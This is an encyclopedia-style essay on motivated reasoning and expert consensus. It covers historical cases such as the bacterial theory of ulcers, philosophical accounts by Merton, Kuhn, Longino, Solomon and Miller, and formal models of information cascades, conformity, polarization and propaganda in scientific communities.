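# Motivated reasoning and consensus formation in expert communities

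## What it means to say that experts agree for social reasons

A consensus is agreement on a claim by most of the people a field considers competent to judge it. Courts, governments and ordinary readers rely on expert consensus because they rarely have the time or training to weigh the evidence themselves. But experts can also agree for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have long argued over how often this happens and how to tell when it does. The argument matters when one side explains away a consensus by saying that the experts share a funder, fear for their careers, or all trained under the same few people. Both sides of the dispute over AI risk (the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) explain away each other's views this way.

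Peptic ulcers give a simple example. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused them. The researchers were wrong, and bacteria were the cause. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to make the point, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for their work. Someone who knew in 1970 only that the specialists agreed could have explained the agreement in at least six ways, and several of them could hold at once:

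- The specialists had seen the same evidence, and it pointed to acid.
- They shared a prior, meaning the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. If all of them had learned that bacteria cannot live in stomach acid, weak evidence would have left all of them doubting the bacterial theory.
- Most of them deferred: they adopted the view because others, whom they thought better informed, held it. (When people copy earlier choices one after another, each for sensible reasons, the result is an information cascade, and most people's own information never reaches the group.)
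- Some conformed. They had doubts and kept quiet because disagreement was costly.
- They had interests in common, such as research money or professional standing, that the acid theory served.
- The field selected for the view. People who accepted the acid theory entered gastroenterology, stayed in it and counted as experts more often than people who did not, so agreement grew without anyone changing their mind.

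The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), finds several social reasons why experts long rejected the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 paper against the theory came from a prominent scientist, while the theory's defenders had low status. Accepted physiology made bacteria in the stomach look implausible. Drug companies had little reason to back a theory on which a single course of antibiotics would replace the continuous use of antacids, which were under patent until 1994. Paul Thagard, by contrast, argues that the delay was due to the bacterial theory itself, which was not a coherent explanation until the mid-1980s. Scholars thus still dispute how much of the old consensus was social, even though the answer is now well known.

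Agreeing for social reasons can also be rational. A family doctor who defers to a competent pathologist is being sensible, and probably ends up with more true beliefs than one who insists on checking everything. Shared interests are a more worrying social reason for agreement, and they work mostly through individual psychology.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced, mostly without the reasoner's awareness, by the conclusion they would like to reach. The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), in which the social psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed several decades of experiments. She used the word "motivated" more broadly than most later writers, counting the wish to be right as a motive too, but she distinguished it from the wish to reach a particular conclusion.

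A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct answer, whatever it is. Experimenters usually create such a goal by making mistakes matter more, for example by telling people that they will have to justify their judgement to others. People with this goal think harder and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But they do not always reason better. In one experiment, people who expected to have to justify their judgement gave more weight than others to irrelevant information, apparently because they had thought about it more.

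Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda's main claim is that such people still try to be rational. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want and build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they cannot build one, they give up the conclusion. They don't realize that their search was biased and that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different answer. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

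In 1989, she and William Klein ran an experiment that illustrates the mechanism. Participants expected to play a history trivia game and first saw a sample of another player's answers, all of them correct. Those who expected him as a partner rated him better at history than those who expected him as an opponent. The participants who expected an opponent also judged that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was good at it, two beliefs that make a perfect score less impressive. But they still rated him above average because they could not ignore the evidence entirely.

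Motivated reasoning differs from confirmation bias, which is favouring what one already believes when seeking, weighing or recalling evidence. A person can show confirmation bias with no stake in the matter. Critics in the 1970s argued that this explained every supposed case of motivated reasoning, because people drew flattering conclusions that fitted what they already thought. In 1987 Kunda designed a study to address this criticism. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such gap, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild. Prior belief alone does not easily explain that pattern. Kunda allowed, however, that prior beliefs might explain a 1979 experiment in which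 supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found fault with the study that went against them.

None of these experiments tested specialists on questions in their own field. But Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate could make someone who also wants a particular answer more biased, because the extra effort would go into better justifications. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this. If she was right, expertise does not obviously protect against this bias, since an expert has more facts and methodological rules to draw on.

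Deliberate spin is different again, because people who spin know they are doing it. Miller takes an example from the historian John Beatty. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, drafted by leading geneticists, that concealed major disagreements among them about safe doses. According to Beatty, the geneticists worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. They did not have to deceive themselves to do this. An outsider who reads only the published report cannot easily tell such a case from honest agreement or collective self-deception.

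### Four views of science as a social activity

Motivated reasoning in individuals does not by itself produce a consensus. If half of a field wants a theory to be true and the other half wants it to be false, their biases push them towards opposite conclusions. Whether a consensus forms therefore depends heavily on how the community is organised, and sociologists and philosophers have taken quite different positions on this.

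The American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that he thought governed science. Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, no matter who makes it. Under what he called communism, findings belong to the whole community. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement and examining beliefs by logic and evidence. Merton meant the fourth norm, disinterestedness, as a feature of the institution, as Hillmert (2021) stresses in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, though people often misread it as a claim that scientists are unusually selfless. A vain and ambitious chemist can work inside a disinterested institution so long as colleagues check her results. Merton did not try to explain the content of scientific theories by social causes, as the historian Steven Shapin pointed out in 1988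 and as *The three Merton theses* discusses.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) extended social explanation to the content of science. On Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, which consists of a formalism, a picture of what the world contains, and a stock of solved problems from which students learn what a good answer looks like. When a new paradigm challenges an old one, the two camps partly disagree about what a good answer is. Neither can prove its case by standards that the other fully accepts, so the winners have to persuade the losers or outlast them. Kuhn thought evidence mattered, but that evidence and logic alone were too weak to settle the dispute.

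In the 1970s and 1980s, a group of sociologists known as the strong programme went further. Their best-known rule is the symmetry principle, which holds that true and false beliefs need the same kinds of explanation. Under this principle, a historian may not write that doctors blamed ulcers on acid because of status and drug-company money, but later blamed bacteria because bacteria cause ulcers. The people who came to accept the bacterial explanation also had teachers, rivals and careers, and nobody could look up the right answer at the time.

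The symmetry principle is hard to fault as a rule for historians, but it does not imply that social factors such as professional interests and political ideologies determine scientific judgement. An experiment can be among the causes of a belief, true or false, alongside the career of the person who ran it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025), by the philosopher Helen Longino, attributes the bolder view to Barry Barnes, Shapin and Harry Collins, who used the principle. Collins has since changed his mind. Miller's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) reports that he now argues outsiders should trust a scientific consensus because the practices and values of science suit empirical inquiry better than any others. The principle is also hard to use against an opponent, because if every belief has social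 causes, finding those of an opponent's belief does not by itself set it apart from one's own.

Several philosophers accepted much of the sociologists' description but denied that it was bad news. They rejected the assumption that, roughly, a belief with a social explanation cannot also have a rational one. Longino (2001) calls this "The Rational-Social Dichotomy" in the title of the opening chapter of *The Fate of Knowledge*.

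In the early 1990s, Philip Kitcher borrowed from economics to build mathematical models of scientists who care more about credit than about truth. He argued that a suitable reward system can still lead such a community towards the truth. Part of his argument concerns the division of labour. If everyone works on the favoured theory, each person has little chance of making the discovery, so an ambitious newcomer may do better with a neglected rival theory. The community then keeps both theories alive, which is useful in case the favoured one is wrong, even though nobody intended it. The weakness is that rewards only discipline people who expect others to check their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that decision models of this kind need a term for the chance of detection within a reasonable time. Even after detection, the penalty can be slow to arrive. *The Lancet* did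 not fully retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, until 2010, years after large studies had found no such link.

Helen Longino emphasizes criticism. A single researcher, however careful, cannot see all of her own assumptions. People who do not share those assumptions can see them, so a community needs members with different backgrounds who argue with each other. On this view, a consensus deserves respect when it has come through criticism from all the relevant perspectives. Longino questions the ideal of a science free of social values in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, and she does not ask scientists to shed theirs before they criticize each other.

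Miriam Solomon, in *Social Empiricism* (2001), is much more sceptical of consensus. She calls anything that inclines scientists towards a theory a "decision vector", and divides these into empirical ones (the theory predicts well, or it works in the laboratory) and non-empirical ones (ideology, pride, a taste for simplicity). She asks how the empirical ones are spread across a field, and does not ask scientists to get rid of the non-empirical ones. If two theories each have some empirical success that the other lacks, scientists should be divided between them in proportion to that success. A consensus is therefore justified only when one theory has all of the empirical success, which Solomon thinks is rare. In her reading, many historical consensuses formed because unrelated biases happened to favour the same theory.

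### Would they have agreed if the claim were false?

Merton, Kitcher, Longino and Solomon can all accept that scientists have mixed motives. They disagree about whether the way science is organized makes its conclusions depend on the facts. For any particular consensus, the question is whether the community would still have agreed on the claim if it had been false.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a test of this kind in 2001 for individual experts. A second expert's agreement with the first adds support, he argued, only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The followers of a guru fail the test. They would repeat whatever the guru said, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the same idea for a whole community. Write $C$ for the fact that a consensus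 exists and $p$ for the claim:

$$\frac{P(p \mid C)}{P(\text{not } p \mid C)} = \frac{P(p)}{P(\text{not } p)} \times \frac{P(C \mid p)}{P(C \mid \text{not } p)}$$

The strength of the evidence from a consensus depends only on the last fraction, which is the probability that the field would agree if the claim were true divided by the probability that it would agree if the claim were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both probabilities are 0.9. The fraction is then 1, and an outsider who started at 50% should stay there. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.3, the fraction is 3, and the outsider should move from 50% to 75%. Social influence can weaken the evidence from a consensus without eliminating it. If two hundred doctors defer to ten independent investigators, their agreement provides roughly as much evidence as ten independent opinions.

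When asking whether experts would still agree if a claim were false, it is sensible to change only the fact and the evidence it would have produced, and to keep the field's funding, training and hierarchy as they were. Some facts produce evidence quickly. If insulin did nothing for type 1 diabetes, doctors would have noticed, whatever their interests. Miller, in his 2024 book, lists features of the harder cases: powerful organizations stand to gain or lose, the claim has become politically contested, or the prediction concerns a slow trend over a century. In these cases, a false claim could go undetected for a long time.

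Aviezer Tucker argued in 2003 that a large and varied community is unlikely to converge on a falsehood by accident. If a group is large, nobody has coerced it, and its members share no ideology, interest or bias that could explain their agreement, then knowledge is the best remaining explanation. Soviet biologists who endorsed Lysenko's theories don't meet these conditions, because those who refused risked the Gulag. Against Solomon, Tucker pointed out that a consensus by coincidence requires many separate biases to favour the same claim, which becomes less likely with each added bias.

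Miller replies that the ulcer case shows unrelated influences do sometimes line up. He also objects that Tucker's calculation concerns unanimity, which real communities almost never reach and a consensus does not require. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all of them believe it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports Miller only partly, because it starts from people who already lean heavily towards the claim. Tucker asked why people with different biases would all lean the same way. If ten independent interest groups were each as likely to favour a claim as to oppose it, all ten would favour it about once in a thousand times. Science contains many thousands of claims, so some accidental consensuses are nearly certain to exist, but this doesn't show that any given consensus is likely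 to be accidental. Someone who dismisses a particular consensus as an alignment of biases still has to identify the biases and explain why they all favour the same claim.

### Miller's three conditions

Miller proposes identifying consensus based on knowledge by ruling out the alternatives. A consensus can fail to rest on knowledge in three ways. Its members may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. They may have been misled by the evidence or by a bias that they have little chance of noticing. Or they may have agreed for some practical purpose, as the geneticists did in 1956. If none of these explains the agreement well, shared knowledge is the best explanation. Miller offers three conditions that together make this likely. A community can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

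One of Miller's conditions is social calibration, which requires the members of a community to share the same formalism, basic picture of the subject matter and standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo seems not to have met this condition. According to one study, delegates could all sign the final document because terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" stayed open to different readings. Physicists who work on quantum mechanics come closer to meeting it, because they all calculate with the same mathematics even though they disagree about what the theory implies about reality. Miller concludes that their consensus covers only the theory's empirical content.

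Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that the consensus rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree, and that members do not ignore or suppress contrary evidence. When toxicologists find that a chemical harms animals and epidemiologists find that it harms people, a flaw specific to one method is unlikely to explain both results. Miller requires only that the evidence appear to agree because scientists have several ways of combining different kinds of study. These can give different answers from the same data, and none is best in every respect.

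Finally, Miller requires social diversity, which he defends with a thought experiment. In it, population studies and chemical analyses of smoke, none visibly flawed, support a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of the research. The evidence still appears consilient, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. If the consensus included researchers without industry money, and both smokers and non-smokers, it would be much harder to explain by anything other than knowledge. Miller compares diversity to random assignment in a clinical trial, which guards against unknown influences as well as known ones.

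Critics can object that requiring diversity asks too much, since science produced many good theories during the centuries when it excluded most women and most people in poorer countries. Miller answers that diversity comes in degrees and that some of those theories were worse than they looked, because the scientists involved were unlikely to think of the alternatives. This is a fair defence of diversity as an aid to inquiry, but it gives little guidance on which kind of diversity a given consensus needs. In the smoking example, the relevant kind is diversity of funding. A field that people join because they already hold a certain view would lack diversity of prior opinion, even if its members differed in sex, nationality and source of income.

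A consensus that fails the conditions may still be correct. Miller says explicitly that failure removes only the support the agreement itself would have given the claim, and that the arguments and data for the claim are as strong or weak as before. A debunking argument holds that a belief lacks support because its cause has no connection with its truth, so it has to establish more than that the consensus fails the conditions.

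The conditions are also hard for outsiders to apply, though outsiders need them most. In his 2024 book Miller argues that laypeople cannot judge whether the evidence supports a consensus, and that even scientists can seldom do so beyond their own specialism. But checking for apparent consilience requires knowing whether the field has ignored or buried contrary results. The historian Naomi Oreskes suggests looking instead at how the community behaves, including whether dissenters have had a real hearing and whether its members can criticise themselves. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science, regards a claim as safe from future revision once at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. He adds that scientists themselves should not use this criterion, because a field that aimed for 95% could reach it by silencing people.

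## Models of how a community reaches agreement

Modellers can estimate how likely a simulated community would be to agree on a claim if it were false. Nobody can measure this for a real field, because its history happened only once. The modeller invents a community, decides which of two options is better, gives the members rules for learning and for talking to each other, and runs the simulation a few thousand times, counting how often they all settle on the worse option. In most of these models the members are honest and handle probabilities perfectly, but they still go wrong fairly often, for reasons that differ from model to model.

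### Copying choices without seeing the reasons

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out the simplest case of an information cascade. People decide one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a new treatment, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal about it that is right with probability $p$, and sees what everyone earlier chose but not why. Anyone who finds adopting and rejecting equally attractive flips a coin.

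Take $p = 2/3$. The first doctor follows her signal. The second can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he flips a coin.

Suppose that the first two doctors adopted the treatment and the third has a bad signal. She knows that the first had a good signal, and that the second either had a good one too or had a bad one and adopted on a coin flip. Two adoptions in a row have probability $p(1+p)/2 = 5/9$ if the treatment is good and $(1-p)(2-p)/2 = 2/9$ if it is bad, so their choices give odds of 5 to 2 in its favour. Her own bad signal halves these to 5 to 4, which is still better than even, so she adopts. She would also have adopted with a good signal, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and adopts whatever his signal is, as does everyone after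 him.

If the first two doctors make different choices, the third is back where the first began. That happens to any given pair with probability $p(1-p) = 2/9$, so a cascade nearly always starts early. The chance that none has begun after ten doctors is about 1 in 1,800. When the treatment is good, each fresh pair starts a correct cascade with probability 5/9, a wrong one with probability 2/9, and otherwise leaves the next pair to try again. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore

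$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{2}{7}$$

or about 29%. A doctor who ignored everybody and followed her own signal would be wrong 33% of the time, so the whole queue does barely better than one person.

A majority vote on the same signals does far better. The majority is wrong 26% of the time with three independent voters, 12% with 11, under 6% with 21, and about 0.03% with 101. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, majority votes become more reliable as the number of voters grows. The doctors in the queue have as much information between them as the voters, but once the cascade has begun, their choices don't reveal any of it.

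An outsider who hears that a thousand doctors in a row have adopted the treatment should put the odds that it is good at 5 to 2. This is stronger evidence than one doctor's independent signal, which would give odds of 2 to 1, but weaker than two matching independent signals, which would give 4 to 1.

This result depends heavily on what people can see. If each doctor announced her signal along with her choice, a long enough run of contrary signals would lead later doctors to switch. The result also depends on the choice being all or nothing. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by In Ho Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one. Experts who publish their data, or who say "60%" instead of "yes", are therefore less exposed to cascades than experts whose colleagues see only which side they took. Peer review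 can be closer to the second situation. If a second journal's referee learns that a first journal turned a paper down, that should make him more inclined to reject it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason to do so.

The order of speaking matters too. If the first doctor's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second doctor defers to her, and everyone's decision ends up depending on her signal alone. If hers is slightly less accurate, the second doctor uses his own, and everyone from the third on is better off. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least expert people to decide first, though they find it hard to imagine that order arising by itself.

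Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in the queue can work out how little evidence the cascade rests on, so a single public signal, even one weaker than a private signal, can be enough to make people use their own information again. With $p = 0.75$ and no public information, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. Adding an average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. By contrast, agreement that people enforce by punishing dissent, or that comes from a liking for conformity, gets sturdier as more people join. A consensus that has survived years of well-publicised contrary results is therefore probably sustained by something other than a pure cascade.

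### Scientists who share their data

Scientists publish results as well as conclusions, so a more realistic model lets community members see each other's evidence. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal built such a model in 1998, and Zollman used it to study science in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007).

In Zollman's version, a group of scientists, again pictured as doctors, choose between two treatments. They all know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either $0.5 + \epsilon$ or $0.5 - \epsilon$. Each doctor starts with a random credence between 0 and 1, which is her probability that B is better. In every round she gives $n$ patients whichever treatment she thinks is better. She then updates her credence by Bayes' theorem on her own results and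 those of the colleagues she is connected to.

Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, write the update rule out in full. In terms of odds, if a doctor sees $k$ successes in $n$ trials of B, then

$$\text{new odds on B} = \text{old odds on B} \times \left(\frac{0.5+\epsilon}{0.5-\epsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

Suppose that B really works 60% of the time and that a doctor with credence 0.6 tries it on ten patients. Seven successes raise her credence to 0.88. Four lower it to 0.4, and she goes back to A. She will see four or fewer successes about 17% of the time, even though B is better and she has made no mistake.

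A doctor who goes back to A also stops producing evidence about B, and treating patients with A adds no new information because everyone already knows how it performs. Only other doctors' results can then persuade that doctor to try B again. If every doctor gives up on B, no more evidence about it arrives and the community stays wrong permanently. A correct consensus is much more stable, because everyone keeps testing B and sees it keep working.

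More communication can therefore make a group more likely to settle on the wrong answer. When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky run can push even B's keenest supporters below 0.5 in the same round. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, the bad run reaches only a few of them. Someone on the far side keeps using B, and her results gradually bring the others back. Zollman compared rings, fully connected groups and wheels (a ring with one extra member in the middle who talks to everyone), with three to ten members, as well as every possible network of six. He found that the more connected groups agreed sooner and were wrong more often.

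Other philosophers took this as a hint about how to organise science, and some suggested that researchers might do better if they knew less about each other's work. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, then reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had set B's success rate at 0.501, just above A's. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B's rate was 0.51 and disappeared at 0.525. It also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and B's rate at 0.501, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. The fully connected group needed 20 rounds on average, while the ring needed 1,977.

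Sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that don't require anyone to withhold results. A community can demand more data before it drops a theory, or keep a few stubborn people working on the unpopular one. Rosenstock's group never found that sparse communication made groups do worse in this version of the model, but in a related model where members sometimes try the option they think is worse, fully connected groups did better than rings.

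Still, the share of model settings in which the effect appears doesn't show how often it matters in real disputes. A thousand patients per doctor per round is a lot, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect grows when the batches are smaller. The questions that experts argue about for decades are presumably also the harder ones. Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments on human groups, from 2008 and 2015, with some evidence for a similar effect. In the 2008 experiment, by Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone, people searched a space of options for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. This evidence is suggestive but far too weak to justify limiting communication among scientists.

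Contacts between real people also change over time. Michalski and colleagues ran the model on a network based on 110 days of recorded human interaction and found outcomes that fixed networks do not produce, such as people whom no evidence ever reaches and disconnected groups that settle on different answers. Zollman (2025) now summarizes this research as finding no simple relation between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

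### When agreement pays

The doctors so far care only about their patients. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave them a second motive. Each doctor now gets an extra payoff $k$ for every neighbour who uses the same treatment and loses $k$ for every neighbour who uses the other one. If $a$ neighbours used A in the last round and $b$ used B, she values A at

$$k(a - b) + \text{her estimate of A's success rate}$$

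and values B the same way with $a$ and $b$ swapped. She still updates her beliefs correctly on all the evidence she sees. What changes is that she may not act on them.

In random networks of ten doctors, with treatment B working 55% of the time and each doctor treating five patients per round, groups without the conformity payoff reached the correct consensus in 96% of runs and the wrong one in 4%. With the conformity payoff at $k = 0.1$, everyone ended up using the better treatment in only 55% of runs and the worse one in 44%. The group split in the remaining 1%.

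The model treats the two options alike, so the chance that everyone uses B when B is worse equals the chance that everyone uses A when B is better. On these figures, universal use of B without conformity is 24 times as likely when B is the better treatment as when it is the worse one. At $k = 0.1$, it is only 1.25 times as likely. An outsider who was 50% confident that B is better, and then saw all the doctors using it, could become 96% confident without conformity but only about 56% confident at $k = 0.1$.

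But $k = 0.1$ is a strong conformity payoff. A majority of just one among a doctor's neighbours shifts the comparison between the treatments by $2k = 0.2$, four times the real difference in their success rates. With $k = 0.0005$, conformity did almost no damage. Weatherall and O'Connor also found that conformity did less harm when the better option was better by a wider margin, because even conformists then have more to lose by going along. Conformity does more harm when there are more than two options. At $k = 0.5$, groups choosing among five treatments found the best one 19% of the time, about the same as choosing at random, compared with more than 88% for groups without the conformity payoff.

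The model also separates what people do from what they think. At $k = 1$, all the doctors acted alike in 99% of runs, but they all believed in what they were doing in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor draw a historical parallel with Charles Maitland, the physician of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu. He had overseen her son's inoculation against smallpox in Turkey and knew that the method worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other British doctors. If experts conform, their private answers should be more divided than their public ones, so anonymous surveys should be informative about conformity in a way that signed statements are not.

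The shape of the network matters much more once doctors want to conform. At $k = 0.1$, rings ended up with the better treatment 87% of the time and wheels only 57%. In a ring, a doctor who stands between users of A and users of B has one neighbour of each kind, so the pressures cancel and she chooses on the evidence. The doctor at the centre of a wheel influences everybody but is also under pressure from everybody. When two tight groups were joined by a single link, between a quarter and a half of runs ended with the groups permanently using different treatments. The doctor at the link stayed with her own group's treatment even though she could see that the other group's was better.

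*Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice* (Martins, 2009) models scientists on a grid who can see which theory their four neighbours favour, but not their neighbours' data. Some of them run experiments, which in this model always support the better theory. At each step, an experimenter is influenced by experiment with probability $\rho$ and by a random neighbour otherwise. If one neighbour supports the better theory and three oppose it, the experiments offset the neighbours' net influence when $\rho = (1-\rho)/2$, or $\rho = 1/3$. When the better theory started with 1% support, it spread only if $\rho$ was above roughly 1/3. Replacing old scientists with less entrenched newcomers also helped it spread, provided that the experimenters trusted their own results enough. This fits Kuhn's view that the winners of a scientific dispute may have to outlast the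 losers.

Conformity can sometimes help a group. In a 2010 paper, Zollman modelled people who each get one piece of private evidence and can share only their opinions. Following the majority often made the group more accurate, because copying was the only way to pool what its members knew. Condorcet's voters do well for much the same reason. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, members can read each other's data directly, so conformity adds little. Which model better fits a given field depends on how much its members read each other's work and how much they rely on reputation.

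Many experiments have shown that people conform, beginning with Solomon Asch's studies around 1950, in which people went along with their peers' obviously wrong answers about 30% of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor also cite a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues that is more relevant to experts. Telling people that the task was important and paying them for correct answers made them conform less when the task was easy but more when it was hard, presumably because people who were unsure looked to the others for help. Higher stakes may therefore increase conformity on the questions that experts find hardest.

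### Distrust of people who disagree

A community can also fail to reach agreement when nobody conforms and everyone sees all the evidence. In the model in *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017), the doctors are all connected and honestly report all of their results, but they doubt results from colleagues whose beliefs are far from their own. The motivating case is Lyme disease. Most physicians think that a short course of antibiotics cures the infection, while a minority treat what they call chronic Lyme with antibiotics for much longer. Both sides want patients to get better and can read the same papers, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry interests.

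To model this, O'Connor and Weatherall replace Bayes' theorem with Jeffrey's rule, which covers evidence that one is unsure of. Suppose that Ian reports a result $E$ to Jill. Her new credence in a hypothesis $H$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E)\,q + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,(1-q)$$

where $q$ is her probability that the result is genuine. If $q = 1$ this is ordinary updating. O'Connor and Weatherall let $q$ fall as the distance $d$ between Ian's and Jill's credences grows, at a speed set by a multiplier $m$. Once $d \times m$ reaches 1, Jill ignores him completely.

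In one of their examples, Ian has credence 0.6 that treatment B is better and Jill has 0.3. Ian tries B on ten patients, sees seven successes and raises his credence to 0.88. If Jill trusted him fully, the same result would raise hers to about 0.68, and she would start using B. With $m = 2$, she rises only to 0.45 and keeps using A. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so she will discount his next report more heavily. If the gap had passed 0.5, she would have ignored his results.

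Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of communities reached the correct consensus, 10% reached the wrong one and 50% split permanently. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen and because a single permanent dissenter was enough for a community to count as split. The more reliable finding is that more distrust produced more splits and left more people with the false belief. Even at $m = 1$, where nobody ignores anyone completely and all communities eventually agree, agreement took two to three times as long.

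It is hard to call Jill unreasonable. Scientists have to judge whose work to trust, and it is natural to doubt someone who seems to be wrong about the main question. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled a community that includes an agent who always reports results skewed towards the worse option, and the ability to discount suspicious evidence protected the others. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that it would be safer to distrust people whose data persistently differ from most other people's, rather than those whose conclusions differ from one's own. That takes more work, and it would be unfair to a lone researcher with a better instrument.

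In this model, experts who have looked at the same evidence can split into two camps even though everyone wants the truth and nobody favours the evidence they like. Such a split therefore doesn't show that either camp is reasoning in bad faith, although it is often taken as a sign that at least one is. The model also makes it easier to see how a selection effect could produce an apparent consensus. If one camp in a split field runs the journals and decides who counts as an expert, an outsider who polls the experts will find near-unanimity, which will mainly reflect which camp chose them.

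### Real results, selectively shared

Someone with an interest in the outcome can mislead people without lying. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the large American cigarette companies had set up, sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet played up research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, asked whether such a campaign could work on perfectly rational readers.

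"How to Beat Science and Influence People" adds two kinds of people to the Bala-Goyal model. Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical of treatment B and update on results from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every scientist's results and passes on those that happen to favour A to all the policy makers. The results are real, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists. Under many settings, the scientists correctly conclude that B is better while the policy makers become nearly certain that A is.

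The propagandist relies on studies whose results are misleading by chance. If B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient trials will show more failures than successes, compared with about 13% of 100-patient trials and fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-patient trials. Large studies therefore leave the propagandist with almost nothing to share. Policy makers in the model also resist better when they hear directly from more of the scientists. Adding scientists to the field does not help if each policy maker still listens to the same few, and it often makes things worse, because each additional study may give the propagandist another misleading result to share.

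Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist pay for research and publish only the results that suit him. His best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With money for 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, making it look as if B never worked. Measuring how much sponsorship shifts real literatures would require publication records. Even without a propagandist, a journalist who reports one study for each side of a controversy slows the public's acceptance of the better theory.

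This partly reverses the lesson that people drew from Zollman. A long disagreement among scientists can protect them from settling too early on the wrong answer, but it also gives the propagandist more time to send out results. If his reports influence the policy makers more in each round than the scientists' reports do, every extra round takes the policy makers further from the truth. The people in this model who hold the false belief may agree completely, but their agreement is nearly worthless as evidence because the propagandist selected much of their information.

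### How many opinions a consensus is worth

All of these models make people's errors depend on one another, and a standard piece of statistics shows how much that costs. Suppose that $n$ experts each estimate some quantity, and that each estimate is the truth plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

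$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\bigl(n + n(n-1)r\bigr) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the correlation between people's errors is $r = 0.2$, one hundred opinions are worth $100/20.8$, or about 4.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 4.98. The number stays below $1/r$, which here is 5, however many people join. One more person whose errors are independent of the group's would therefore add more than another million people from the same pool. Even $r = 0.05$ reduces a hundred opinions to the equivalent of about 17.

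The formula applies when all the experts are equally accurate and their opinions get equal weight. The correlation can vary between pairs, as long as $r$ is the average over all pairs. In the earlier case of two hundred doctors who defer to ten investigators, twenty to each, the average correlation is 19/199 and the formula gives exactly 10, the number of investigators.

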